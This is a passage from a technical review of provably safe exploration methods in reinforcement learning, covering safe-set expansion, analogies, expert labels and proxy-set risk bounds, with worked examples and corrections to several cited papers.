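1. The designer supplies an initial safe set, with known routes between all the states in it.
2. The algorithm computes F(x,a) for every state and action.
3. It adds each state that has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set, and repeats this until no more states qualify.
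4. The agent travels by known transitions to a state in the safe set and takes one untried action there, again only if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set.
5. The algorithm records the outcome, which may shrink many of the sets F(x,a), and goes back to step 3.

The main theorem is that if the safe set is safe before step 3, it is still safe afterwards. This is because from any newly added state, the agent has an action that takes it into the old safe set, and from there it already knows a way back. The guarantee holds with certainty.

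In one test problem, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is dry between −3 and 3, gets muddier further out, and traps the robot at a distance of 9 or more from 0. A jump of length a moves the robot by exactly a on dry ground and by less in mud. The constants are L_x = 3 and L_a = 1, and the initial safe set is the dry ground. Suppose the robot has jumped from 3 to 0 and from −3 to 0. Because L_x = 3, the same jump from 3 + d as from 3 must land within 3d of 0. The landing point is sure to be inside the safe set if d is at most 1, so the edge of the safe set moves from 3 to 4. The other edge moves to −4 in the same way. In the next round, the robot may land up to 4 from 0, so the edge moves to 4.33. Further rounds bring the edge towards 4.5, but it cannot pass that point until the robot collects more data.

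In the simulation, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while robots using the safe methods never did. Bıyık and colleagues also found that the agent did better when it chose the actions that most reduced its uncertainty than when it chose those it expected to add the most states to the safe set. On a second problem with hilly ground, the agent that tried to add states stayed near one edge from its 220th action until the test ended at action 2,000. None of the methods reached the largest possible safe set there within 600 actions. The method becomes impractical in higher dimensions because the number of states along the edge grows exponentially.

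Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered an agent that knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. A planetary rover is again the example: it can tell which square it will drive to, but not how steep the ground is there. Each state has a safety value g(x), which must stay at or above a threshold h, and the agent measures it with some noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns the measurements into a confidence interval for g at every state. With ℓ(x′) as the lower end of that interval, a state x passes the safety test if some state x′ that is already in the safe set satisfies

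$$\ell(x')-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h.$$

Suppose slopes steeper than 25 degrees (a gradient of 0.466) are unsafe, the gradient at x′ is at most 0.30, and gradients change by at most 0.01 per metre. Then every square within 16 metres of x′ passes.

The agent may still get stranded in a state that passes the test, so Wachi and Sui add two requirements. The state must belong to the reachable set, the states one move from the current safe set. It must also belong to the returnable set, the states from which the agent can get back to the safe set through states that pass the test. Since the agent knows all the transitions, it can check both requirements by searching a map, without moving.

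The SNO-MDP algorithm first expands the safe set and then maximises reward inside it. The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it can certify as safe to a given accuracy. On a 40 by 30 grid of real Martian terrain, SNO-MDP collected 49% of the reward available to an agent that knew everything from the start. A version that stopped expanding the safe set once further expansion seemed unlikely to increase the reward collected 81%. No method, including the older ones used for comparison, took an unsafe action. However, the experiments used a fixed width for the confidence intervals, not the width the theorem prescribes, so the absence of unsafe actions doesn't test the theorem directly.

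### Practising on similar actions

When outcomes are random, one observation no longer shows where an action leads. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter addressed this case in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021) with an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration. They compare the method to practising on a tightrope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which harmless-looking ones lead to a state where every action is dangerous.

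The designer supplies a function α that matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another, so that a step forward on the practice rope corresponds to a step forward on the real one. The designer also supplies a bound Δ on how much the probabilities differ:

$$\sum_y\big|P(x,a,y)-P(\tilde x,\tilde a,\alpha(y))\big|\ \le\ \Delta.$$

The agent tries the safe pair (x̃,ã) n times. In an MDP with N states, its estimated probabilities are then within

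$$w=\sqrt{\frac{2\left[\ln(2^N-2)+\ln(1/\delta')\right]}{n}}$$

of the true ones in total, except with probability δ′. For the untried pair (x,a), the margin of error is w + Δ.

A margin of error alone can never show that a dangerous outcome is impossible, just as the 3/n bound never reaches zero, however many trials pass without a failure. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every transition probability is either zero or at least some known number τ. Under this assumption, an outcome the agent has never seen is impossible if the margin is below τ. As a precaution, the algorithm requires a margin below τ/2 before ruling an outcome out.

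The smallest non-zero probability in the five-state example is 0.1. With τ = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.05, the agent needs about 5,100 harmless trials of a perfect analogue, or about 20,500 if Δ is 0.025. If τ were 0.00001, even a perfect analogue would require about 500 billion harmless trials.

After enough trials, the algorithm selects the pairs that the agent can reach from the safe set and return from. It then removes any pair that might lead to a state with no safe action, and repeats the whole procedure until nothing changes. The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is bounded by a polynomial. The polynomial bound requires the strong assumption that whenever the safe set could grow, each action on the way back from the new pair has an analogue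 inside the safe set with Δ at most τ/4. Without this assumption, the agent stays safe but may stop exploring too early.

In a grid world of islands surrounded by dangerous states, three standard algorithms entered dangerous states 85, 915 and 5,016 times on average. In a platform game, they did so 83, 768 and 542 times. The safe algorithms never entered a dangerous state in either environment. The standard algorithms also had access to the analogies, so the difference arose because the safe algorithms refused uncertified actions.

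### Learning from safe and unsafe labels

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) used a human expert to supply the missing safety information. Between episodes, the expert can label any action in a state the agent has visited as safe or unsafe, even if the agent has never taken that action. Transitions may be random and unknown, but the agent must know one policy that is always safe, such as standing still, and the designer must supply a class of candidate safety rules that contains the true one.

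The agent keeps every rule that is consistent with the labels so far. For each action, the region of disagreement consists of the states where the action is safe under some of these rules and unsafe under others. Suppose that a vehicle can turn safely up to some unknown speed, and that the expert has labelled a turn at 2 metres per second safe and one at 6 unsafe. The region of disagreement lies between 2 and 6, and a label at 4 halves it. The agent uses only policies that are safe under every remaining rule, and among these it looks for the ones most likely to visit the region of disagreement. There, it takes an action known to be safe and leaves the uncertain ones for the expert to label.

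Given these assumptions, the algorithm, SABRE, never takes an unsafe action. The main theorem describes how much data SABRE needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of optimal. If each episode has H steps, the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, but the number of labels grows only as H² log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the episodes by at least 100 and the labels by about 3. In a test with 7,000 episodes of five steps, SABRE learned a nearly optimal policy without taking an unsafe action, and the expert labelled about 0.2% of the state-action pairs that came up.

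### When the assumed similarity is wrong

All five methods need something to carry knowledge to the edge of the safe region.

| Method | Unknown at the start | What carries knowledge outward | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Transitions | A prior belief that links them | Each plan allows a return with probability η |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Deterministic transitions | Lipschitz constants for outcomes | Certain safety |
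| Wachi and Sui | Safety values of states | Smoothness of those values | Safety with probability 1 − δ |
| Roderick and colleagues | Random transitions | Analogies between state-action pairs | Safety with probability 1 − δ |
| Bennett and colleagues | Transitions and safety labels | A class of rules containing the true one | Certain safety |

The agent may be unable to detect an error in this assumption before it matters. On dry ground, the jumping robot always moves by exactly the length of its jump, so its data there fit a constant of L_x = 1. With that value, the same two observations move the edge of the safe set from 3 to 6 in one round and to 9 in the next. The algorithm then counts as safe a position where the robot can't move at all, and no observation has contradicted the constant. A constant that is too large is safe but slows exploration. In the hilly problem, the slope keeps getting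 steeper, so no constant is valid over the whole line, and Bıyık and colleagues used one that holds only near the centre.

A wrong analogy does similar damage. In the five-state example, action 2 in state 3 is harmless and action 1 has a hazard of 0.8, so the true distance between them is 1.6 out of a possible 2. If the designer sets Δ to zero, the agent will certify action 1 as safe after thousands of harmless trials of action 2. A correct analogy may also be useless. Action 1 has the same outcomes in states 2 and 3, but it is dangerous in both, so the agent has nowhere safe to practise it.

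With binary labels, the algorithm can mistake unsafe states for safe ones if its class of rules is too simple. If the vehicle in the earlier example also becomes unstable at speeds around 1 metre per second, no single speed limit separates the safe speeds from the unsafe ones. The algorithm would still infer from "safe" labels at 0 and 2 that 1 is safe. Bennett and colleagues name this dependence on the class of rules as a major limitation of their work.

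Even when their assumptions are correct, these methods can lose reward. All except Moldovan and Abbeel's certify only actions that carry no hazard. In the five-state example, the best policy with no risk earns 2.18, compared with 3.97 under a limit of p = 0.5. Even if the agent learned the hazard of action 1 exactly, it could not take the risk that the limit allows.

### What later work has changed

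Besides a Lipschitz constant, Wachi and Sui need a bound on the safety function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is. They took this assumption from earlier work on SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning systems safely. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that too small a bound easily leads to safety violations in algorithms of this type, while too large a bound can stop exploration. Theory offers few concrete numbers, so users have little basis for choosing a value.

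*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the assumed bound with an estimate from data that is large enough with high probability, and removes the need for a Lipschitz constant. It still requires an assumption, because any such estimate needs the function to be regular in some way. The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on the older assumptions of a known Lipschitz constant and an initial safe set.

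Random transitions are now less of an obstacle. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe-set expansion to them by checking that the agent can safely reach a new state and return from it when outcomes are uncertain. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) expands a set of policies instead of states, and each policy must end in the safe set under all dynamics consistent with the data. The agent can't discover safe policies that are cut off from the ones it knows, because reaching them would mean trying policies that might be unsafe.

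Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, use a simulator in place of a similarity assumption. Before each action, their algorithm simulates the result and rejects the action if it cannot find a way back to the previous state. This works when the agent can never leave an unsafe state, because any state with a way back to safety must then be safe. In training on a pole-balancing task, an ordinary learning algorithm violated the constraints in 77.3% of episodes. With the check, it had no violations and earned almost the same reward, 534 compared with 542. In a separate test among obstacles, the check never accepted an unsafe action but rejected many safe ones. It rejected about nine times as many safe actions when the agent had to return to within 0.075 of the previous state as when it had to return to within 0.15.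 The method assumes that the simulator reproduces the real transitions exactly, so these results do not measure the effect of simulator errors.

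## A buffer that every path must cross: measuring risk with proxy sets, 2023

In two conference papers from 2023, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu assumed that the designer knows which states the agent must pass through on its way into U, instead of making assumptions about similarity. *Online learning of safety function for Markov decision processes* also requires the designer to know the hazards in those states, but *Online model-free safety verification for Markov decision processes without safety violation*, which followed in December, does not. Both papers estimate the risk of a given policy. Mazumdar and colleagues turned to finding the best policy only in 2024.

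### What counts as a buffer

The group's definition of a buffer, or proxy set, has changed over time. The December 2023 paper introduces it as the set of states that are near the forbidden set in a probabilistic sense. The 2024 version is a condition on hitting times. If τ_B is the first time at which the agent is in B, then B is a proxy set when, under an arbitrary policy,

$$\tau_B<\tau_U\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

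The agent then cannot enter U without having been in B first.

Taken literally, the inequality fails in harmless episodes where the agent reaches the goal without visiting B or U, because both hitting times are infinite and neither is smaller. The condition therefore has to apply only to episodes that reach U. This restriction makes no difference in the five-state example, because every episode from state 1 visits state 2 or state 3.

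The 2024 definition also does not specify the starting state. If every episode starts in state 1, then state 1 alone is a buffer, since every path to U begins there, but it does not help the designer locate the danger. The 2026 version by Mazumdar and colleagues requires the condition to hold for every policy and every living starting state. This excludes state 1 alone as a buffer, because an episode that starts in state 3 can enter U without visiting state 1.

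The same version adds a second condition, that for every state x in the buffer

$$\sum_a \kappa(x,a)=1.$$

The paper describes the formula in words as reaching U in a single transition with probability one. But the formula adds up the hazards of different actions, and the agent takes only one action at a time. Three actions with a hazard of 0.5 each would give a sum of 1.5. If the verbal description were right, the agent could not survive in the buffer, yet the paper assumes that every buffer state has a safe action.

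Their own example violates the formula, because the hazards add up to only 0.8 in states 2 and 3, which they name as the proxy set. Any buffer must contain both states to satisfy the hitting-time condition, so no set satisfies both conditions in this example. The mistake matters little, because the proof that their baseline policy is safe never uses the second condition. Changing "equal to 1" to "greater than 0" would fix it, and would also match the 2024 paper's informal statement that the proxy set contains all the states from which the agent can move into U.

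With that change, the definition picks out the smallest possible buffer:

$$B_{\min}=\{x\in H:\ \kappa(x,a)>0\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

To see why, suppose that an episode can start in any living state. Let x be a living state where some action a has a positive hazard. If the episode starts in x and the policy chooses a, the agent may enter U on its first step, having visited no living state except x. Every buffer must therefore contain x. Conversely, the last living state before any entry into U must have an action with a positive hazard, so every path into U passes through B_min.

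Adding living states to a buffer always gives another buffer, and H itself is a buffer. The 2024 paper uses H as the buffer when the designer knows nothing about which states border U. A wider buffer has a drawback that depends on how the agent behaves inside it.

Leaving out a state is much worse. Suppose the designer overlooks state 2 and treats state 3 as the whole buffer. A policy that always takes action 1 in states 1 and 2, and action 2 in state 3, has no risk from state 3. It therefore appears safe everywhere, but its risk from state 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To draw the buffer correctly, the designer needs to know which hazards are zero, but not the exact sizes of the others.

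Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) use the same set in *SAFEADAPT*, but call its members "safety-critical states", meaning states in which at least one action might lead to an unsafe state on the next step. They argue that engineers can often say which actions are forbidden in which states even when they don't know the transition probabilities. They want to retrain a neural network for a new task without losing its safety on the old one. Before retraining, they compute a region of network parameters in which every policy prefers a safe action in every safety-critical state. After each update, they move the parameters back into that region if the update has taken them outside it.

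Using the buffer this way requires no estimate of risk, because the labels are the same for a hazard of 0.00001 as for a hazard of 0.8. However, the agent must always take its most probable action. In the five-state example, a policy that gives action 2 a probability of 0.51 in states 2 and 3 is safe by the definition of Anisimov and colleagues. If the agent instead chose its actions at random with those probabilities, and chose between the two actions in state 1 with equal probability, its risk would be about 0.41.

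### Splitting the risk at the buffer

A buffer divides every dangerous episode into the part before the agent first enters the buffer and the part after it. Suppose the agent starts in a living state x and follows a fixed policy π. If it enters U, it must have entered the buffer before, and it did so for the first time at exactly one state z. From then on, only the current state matters for what follows, so its chance of reaching U before the goal is S(z), whatever route it took to z. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding over the possible entry points gives

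$$S_\pi(x)=\sum_{z\in B}F_\pi(x,z)\,S_\pi(z),$$

where F(x,z) is the probability that the agent enters the buffer before reaching the goal, and that it enters at z:

$$F_\pi(x,z)=\Pr(\tau_B<\tau_E,\;X_{\tau_B}=z\mid X_0=x).$$

In the five-state example, the agent's first move always takes it into the buffer. The sum that confirmed the best policy's risk, 0.46875 × 0.16 + 0.53125 × 0.8 = 0.5, is therefore a case of this formula.

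This formula counts only first entries. The expected number of visits to state 3 is 0.625, higher than the entry probability of 0.53125 because the agent sometimes arrives from state 2. The risk of 0.16 in state 2 already includes those arrivals, so using visits would count them twice and give 0.575. Visits must be multiplied by hazards instead of risks, which also gives 0.5 (0.625 × 0.8).

The entry probabilities add up to the chance of reaching the buffer at all, which is at most 1. It follows that

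$$S_\pi(x)\ \le\ \Pr(\tau_B<\tau_E)\,\max_{z\in B}S_\pi(z)\ \le\ \max_{z\in B}S_\pi(z).$$

If every buffer state is p-safe, then every living state is p-safe. A state's risk is at most the probability of entering the buffer from that state times the worst risk in the buffer, which gives a tighter bound when the agent seldom comes near U. If the agent enters the buffer in one episode out of ten and the worst risk there is 0.8, its risk from the start is at most 0.08.

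In their 2024 paper, Mazumdar and colleagues state a stronger result as a lemma, citing the December 2023 paper. The lemma says that the risk from a state outside the buffer is no greater than the risk from any buffer state. Even the safest buffer state would then give an upper bound. The five-state example contradicts this, because under the best policy the risk is 0.5 from state 1 and 0.16 from state 2. A designer who relied on the lemma could check only state 2 and underestimate the risk of the whole episode by a factor of about three.

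The paper's main use of the lemma is still valid after the correction, because it needs only the maximum. The paper applies the lemma to show that a baseline policy is safe, after proving separately that the policy is p-safe at every buffer state.

How close the maximum comes to the true risk depends on the policy. The table compares four policies for the five-state example.

| Policy | Risk from 1 | Risk from 2 | Risk from 3 | Maximum over the buffer |
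|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin in every state | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Best policy with a risk of at most 0.5 from state 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, but always action 1 in state 1 | 0.224 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best policy with a risk of at most 0.5 from every living state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bound is nearly exact for the coin-tossing policy, because both buffer states are about equally dangerous, but it is more than three times too high for the policy in the third row. A designer who accepts only policies whose maximum is at most 0.5 will reject both policies that concentrate their risk in state 3. The designer is in effect solving the stricter problem of Wisniewski and Bujorianu, which applies the limit at every living state, and gives up about 0.2 of reward.

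The agent's behaviour outside the buffer can affect the risk inside it, because the agent may leave the buffer and come back. Mazumdar and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that overall safety remains guaranteed when the agent follows a safe baseline in the buffer and an arbitrary policy elsewhere.

Consider a single buffer state z where the agent's action has a hazard of 0.01 and otherwise takes it out of the buffer. From outside, it returns to z with probability r and reaches the goal with probability 1 − r. The risk at z then satisfies

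$$S(z)=0.01+0.99\,r\,S(z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad S(z)=\frac{0.01}{1-0.99\,r}.$$

The risk is about 0.011 with r = 0.1 and about 0.50 with r = 0.99, even though the agent behaves identically inside the buffer in both cases. An arbitrary policy outside the buffer is therefore safe only if the baseline is cautious enough for the largest possible number of returns. The 2024 and 2026 papers ensure this with a known upper limit on episode length.

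### Learning the risk from experience

Because of the maximum bound, checking a policy only requires measuring its risk in the buffer. Without the transition probabilities, the agent cannot solve the recursion for the risk directly, but it can sample transitions. Wisniewski and Bujorianu had shown that the safety function solves the same kind of equation as the value function, which gives the expected total cost from each state. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating value functions from experience, therefore also works for the risk.

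The agent keeps an estimate Ŝ(x) for each living state and sets the estimate to zero in E and U, where the episode is over. Suppose it takes action a in state x and lands in y. It then moves its estimate for x a small step towards a target, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

$$\hat S(x)\leftarrow \hat S(x)+\alpha\,\big[\text{target}-\hat S(x)\big].$$

The two papers from 2023 differ in the target. The earlier one requires the designer to know the probabilities of moving from the buffer into U, so the agent can look up the hazard of each action:

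$$\text{target}=\kappa(x,a)+\hat S(y).$$

The December paper replaces the known hazard with what happened on that step:

$$\text{target}=\mathbf 1[y\in U]+\hat S(y).$$

The first term is 1 if the agent has just entered U and 0 otherwise. Its average over many trials of action a is κ(x,a), so both targets have the same average, and both methods estimate the true risk.

A single update shows how they differ. Suppose the current estimate for state 2 is 0.3, the step size is 0.1, and the agent takes action 1, whose hazard is 0.8. With the known hazard, the target is 0.8 and the estimate rises to 0.35, whether the agent enters U or escapes to the goal. With observed entries, the estimate rises to 0.37 if the agent enters U and falls to 0.27 if it escapes. The average is still 0.35, since the agent enters U in 80% of cases, but an escape moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

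The difference grows as the hazard shrinks. If an agent learns from observed entries and the hazard is 0.001, its estimate will drift down for hundreds of trials until an entry pushes it up again. If the agent knows the hazard, it can add the right contribution to its estimate on every trial, including those without an entry. It then only has to learn how it moves among the living states, and it can learn most of that without danger.

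Assuming that the hazards are known, though, skips the hardest part of the problem. A designer might know them for a machine that engineers have tested until it failed, but not for a new treatment or an unfamiliar building. In those cases the December method applies instead, and it has to learn the hazards from actual entries into U.

### Evaluating a risky policy while following a cautious one

The simplest way to collect the data is to follow the policy under evaluation, but this may be unsafe. In the December method, the agent instead follows a cautious baseline policy in the buffer and must then correct for the difference between the two policies.

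Let π be the policy under evaluation and μ the behaviour policy, the one that the agent actually follows. Each action gets an importance weight

$$\rho(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)},$$

and in its standard form the update becomes

$$\hat S(x)\leftarrow\hat S(x)+\alpha\,\rho(x,a)\,\big[\mathbf 1[y\in U]+\hat S(y)-\hat S(x)\big].$$

The weights work because μ(a|x) × ρ(x,a) = π(a|x). The agent takes action a with probability μ(a|x), and the weight ρ(x,a) scales the action's effect on the estimate to what it would have been under π. Outside the buffer, the agent can follow π, which makes all the weights there 1.

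In the December paper's experiment, the baseline takes the safe action with probability 0.96 and the risky one with probability 0.04. The policy under evaluation takes the risky action half the time. Risky actions therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.04 = 12.5, and safe ones a weight of 0.5/0.96, or about 0.52. This baseline lowers the risk in the five-state example, with a coin toss in state 1, from 0.42 to about 0.035.

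Each update covers one step, so it uses only one weight. A method that corrected the final outcome at the end of the episode would have to multiply the weights of all the actions in the episode. Just two risky actions would give the episode a weight of about 156.

Even a single weight of 12.5 can push an estimate outside the range 0 to 1 if the step size is too large. With α = 0.1, the effective step is 1.25, which overshoots the target. If the estimate for state 2 is 0.3 and the agent takes action 1 and enters U, the new estimate is 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.7 = 1.175, which cannot be a probability. If the agent takes action 1 and avoids U, the new estimate is −0.075. The estimates are sure to stay between 0 and 1 only if α is at most 0.08, but the agent then learns slowly from safe actions, with an effective step of about 0.04.

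Importance weighting also requires the baseline to take every action that the policy under evaluation might take. If the baseline never takes action 1 in state 3, there are no observations to reweight, and the formula for the weight divides by zero. A baseline that takes no risks therefore cannot be used to estimate the hazard of a risky action. The 4% of choices that are risky provide the information about U, but they also cause the accidents.

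An estimate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 accidents (entries into U) under either policy, provided that only the risky action can lead into U and its hazard is small. The random error in a count of N entries is about √N, so the relative error is about 1/√N. The weight multiplies each entry by the same 12.5, which leaves the relative error unchanged. At a hazard of 0.001, the agent reaches 100 entries after about 200,000 visits if it takes the risky action half the time, and after about 2.5 million visits if it follows the baseline.

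For larger hazards, the baseline reduces the total number of entries into U a little. In the five-state example, an agent that follows the coin-tossing policy needs about 2,400 visits to state 3 to estimate the risk from that state with a standard error of 0.01, and it enters U about 960 times. With the baseline and the weighted update, it needs about 20,400 visits and enters U about 650 times. That is about a third fewer entries, even though the risk on each visit is lower by a factor of 12.5.

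Spreading the accidents over more episodes may still be worthwhile. A workshop that can repair one robot a week would much prefer occasional collisions to many at once. In a clinical setting, however, about the same number of patients would be harmed before the estimate was good enough to use.

### The 12-state experiment

The December paper tests the method over 10 million episodes on an MDP with 12 states, using a risk limit of p = 0.1 and the baseline described above. The experimenters know the test problem's transition probabilities, so they can compare the estimates with the true risks.

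The largest question is why the estimated risk from state 6 under the behaviour policy is 0.0155, about half the true value of 0.0314. The importance weights cannot explain the gap, because the agent was following the behaviour policy itself, so every weight is 1. The length of the run doesn't explain it either, since even 100 entries for each of the 12 states would have required only 1,200 entries, and the agent had vastly more.

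The gap may have arisen because the agent hardly ever visited state 6. With 10,000 independent observations, the standard error of a frequency of 0.0314 is about 0.0017, and the gap is nine times as large. Chance would plausibly produce such a gap only with a few hundred observations or fewer. Alternatively, the step size may have been fixed. With α = 0.01, an estimate depends mainly on the last few hundred visits, so its random error persists however many visits the agent makes. A step size that shrinks over time would remove this problem.

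Both values are well below the limit of 0.1, so the error does not change the verdict here. But it is dangerous because it understates the risk. With a limit of 0.02, the designer would have accepted state 6 as safe when its true risk was more than 50% over the limit. A temporal-difference estimate comes with no margin of error, so the designer cannot tell whether 0.0155 is accurate.

At the true risks, 10 million episodes under the baseline lead to roughly 640,000 entries into U, or about 6.4 per 100 episodes. The phrase "without safety violation" in the paper's title therefore means only that the behaviour policy stays within the permitted risk. A limit of 0.1 permits up to a million entries over a run of this length. These entries are harmless in a simulation, but a physical system would have to survive each one.

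The 6.4% risk is also higher than the 4% probability of a risky action, because the agent can visit the buffer several times in one episode. If the safe actions are harmless, each visit adds at most 0.04 to the risk, so a risk of 0.064 requires an average of at least 1.6 visits per episode. By the same arithmetic, the baseline is certain to meet the limit of 0.1 only if it averages at most 2.5 visits. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot calculate that average in advance, so it needs some other guarantee that its baseline is cautious enough.

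## Bounding the hazard inside the buffer with one safe action, 2024 to 2026

If every buffer state is p-safe, so is every other living state. The designer still has to show that the buffer states are p-safe. Repeated visits can raise their risk well above the hazard of a single visit. With a hazard of 0.04 per visit, the risk is 0.04 if the agent never returns to the buffer, but 0.04/(1 − 0.96 × 0.9), or about 0.294, if each survived visit leads back there with probability 0.9. The designer therefore has to limit both the hazard per visit and the number of visits. In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues obtained both limits from prior knowledge. One known safe action in each buffer state limits the hazard, and a known maximum episode length limits the visits.

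### A baseline policy from one harmless action

In the 2024 version, a safe action has a hazard of exactly zero. The designer must name a safe action for each buffer state and must know an upper bound T on episode length, in steps. In the buffer, the baseline policy takes the safe action with probability q and divides the remaining 1 − q equally among the other actions. Outside the buffer, the agent may take any action.

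On any visit to a buffer state x, the safe action adds nothing to the hazard. The other actions have unknown hazards, but none can exceed 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,\kappa(x,a)\ \le\ q\cdot 0+(1-q)\cdot 1 = 1-q.$$

Outside the buffer the hazard is zero, because only buffer states border U. The risk equals the average total hazard over an episode, and an episode has at most T steps. Therefore

$$S(x)\le T(1-q),\qquad\text{which is at most } p \text{ if}\qquad q\ \ge\ 1-\frac{p}{T}.$$

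With T = 5 and p = 0.5, the agent must take the safe action at least 90% of the time.

This argument works from any living state, without the faulty lemma about buffer states that the 2024 proof uses to extend the result to the rest of the living set. It also holds however the policy divides the remaining probability, so the designer could give all of it to the action most worth learning about.

The quantity T(1 − q) also limits the average number of untested actions the agent takes in the buffer per episode. The baseline is safe because it makes such actions rare, at most p per episode on average. With p = 0.01, that is at most one untested action per 100 episodes on average. If the agent divides its trials equally among ten untested actions, it tries each at most once per 1,000 episodes on average. By the 3/n rule, about 30 clean trials would show that one action's hazard in one state is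 at most 0.1. Collecting them would take at least 30,000 episodes on average.

### Allowing the safe action a small hazard

A completely harmless action may not exist. A robot that brakes can still slide, and a patient can react badly to the mildest treatment. For this reason the 2026 version by Mazumdar and colleagues lets the safe action have a hazard of up to h, a number the designer knows. The hazard on each buffer visit is then at most

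$$q\,h+(1-q)=1-q(1-h),$$

and multiplying by T and requiring the result to be at most p gives

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{1-p/T}{1-h}.$$

Since q is a probability, this is possible only if h is at most p/T. The paper's definition of a safe action requires only that h be less than p. With p = 0.5, an action with a hazard of 0.3 would count as safe, although five visits carry a risk of 1 − 0.7⁵, about 0.83. A separate assumption in the paper imposes the stricter condition.

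For T = 5 and p = 0.5, the permitted hazard per step is 0.1. A safe action with hazard h = 0.05 uses half of that, so q rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. Untested actions then make up about 5% of the choices in the buffer instead of 10%. At h = 0.1, q reaches 1, and the agent learns nothing about any other action in the buffer.

Adding up hazards slightly overstates the risk, because an agent that enters U on its second step faces no hazard on the third. If the hazard is at most k on every step, the agent survives T steps with probability at least (1 − k)^T, so its risk is at most 1 − (1 − k)^T. For k = 0.1 and T = 5, this bound is 0.41, while adding the hazards gives 0.5. A designer who used this formula with a harmless safe action could lower q from 0.9 to 0.871.

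The correction hardly matters when the limit p is small. For p = 0.01, it raises the permitted hazard per step from 0.002 to 0.00201. The worst case can also occur, for example if a robot walking along a cliff edge is in the buffer on every step and every untested action sends it over. Its risk is then exactly 1 − (1 − k)^T, so when p is small, a designer who knows only T and h cannot improve much on the theorem.

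### How loose the bound is in the five-state example

Mazumdar and colleagues apply the baseline to the five-state example with T = 5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Action 2 is the safe action in states 2 and 3, and the agent tosses a fair coin in state 1. (The 2024 paper prints the probability 0.9 next to action 1, the dangerous one. This must be a misprint, since that policy would have a risk of 0.73, and the 2026 version prints it correctly.)

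The theorem guarantees a risk of at most 0.5, but the risk calculated from the published transition probabilities is below 0.1 from every starting state considered here. The agent takes the dangerous action 10% of the time, so the hazard in each buffer state is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is also the total risk from state 3. From state 2, the agent sometimes moves to state 3, which raises the risk to 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.0944. The risk from state 1 is the average of the risks from states 2 and 3, 0.0872.

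The 2026 paper reports 0.116 for the same policy and transition probabilities. The risk would be exactly 0.116 if action 2 in state 2 always led to state 3, instead of doing so with probability 0.2. The risk from state 2 would then be 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.152, and the average of 0.152 and 0.08 is 0.116. An error in calculating the baseline's risk seems the most likely explanation, since the paper's optimal policy and reward do match the published probabilities. Both figures are far below the limit.

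The gap between 0.5 and 0.0872 closes in stages as the designer learns more about the example.

| What the designer knows | Visits counted | Hazard per visit | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes last at most 5 steps | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Episodes last at most 3 steps | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| At most 2 of those steps start in the buffer | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The dangerous action has a hazard of 0.8 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
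| The agent visits the buffer 1.09 times on average | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.0872 |

The last row is exact. Every episode visits the buffer at least once, and a second visit follows in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9% of episodes. Most of the slack comes from counting five visits, which inflates the bound by a factor of 4.6. Treating the dangerous action as certain to lead into U inflates it by only a further factor of 1.25.

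This caution slows learning. A designer who fully knew the example could lower q to about 0.40 and still keep the risk from state 1 at 0.5. The agent would then take the dangerous action on 60% of its buffer visits, so it would learn about that action six times as fast. Its average reward would rise from 2.32 to 3.31. It would also enter U nearly six times as often, which the limit allows.

### When no fixed T exists

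Both versions of the theorem depend on T, the maximum episode length, but neither paper properly justifies assuming that such a maximum exists. The 2024 paper treats an episode that ends with probability one as if it had a fixed maximum length. The 2026 paper assumes that the agent eventually leaves the living and forbidden states under every deterministic policy, and infers a maximum length from that. But an episode that is certain to end may still last any number of steps.

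In a loop-free problem, the agent passes through a series of layers and never returns to an earlier one, so the number of layers limits the length of every episode. In *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019) call the loop-free assumption restrictive and say that it fails in many realistic environments.

In a finite MDP, a fixed T can hold for every policy only if the living states contain no loop, because actions that can take the agent round a loop once can do so any number of times. Without loops, the agent can visit each buffer state at most once, so the designer can replace T with the number of buffer states whenever that number is smaller. In the five-state example, this replaces 5 with 2 and lowers q from 0.9 to 0.75.

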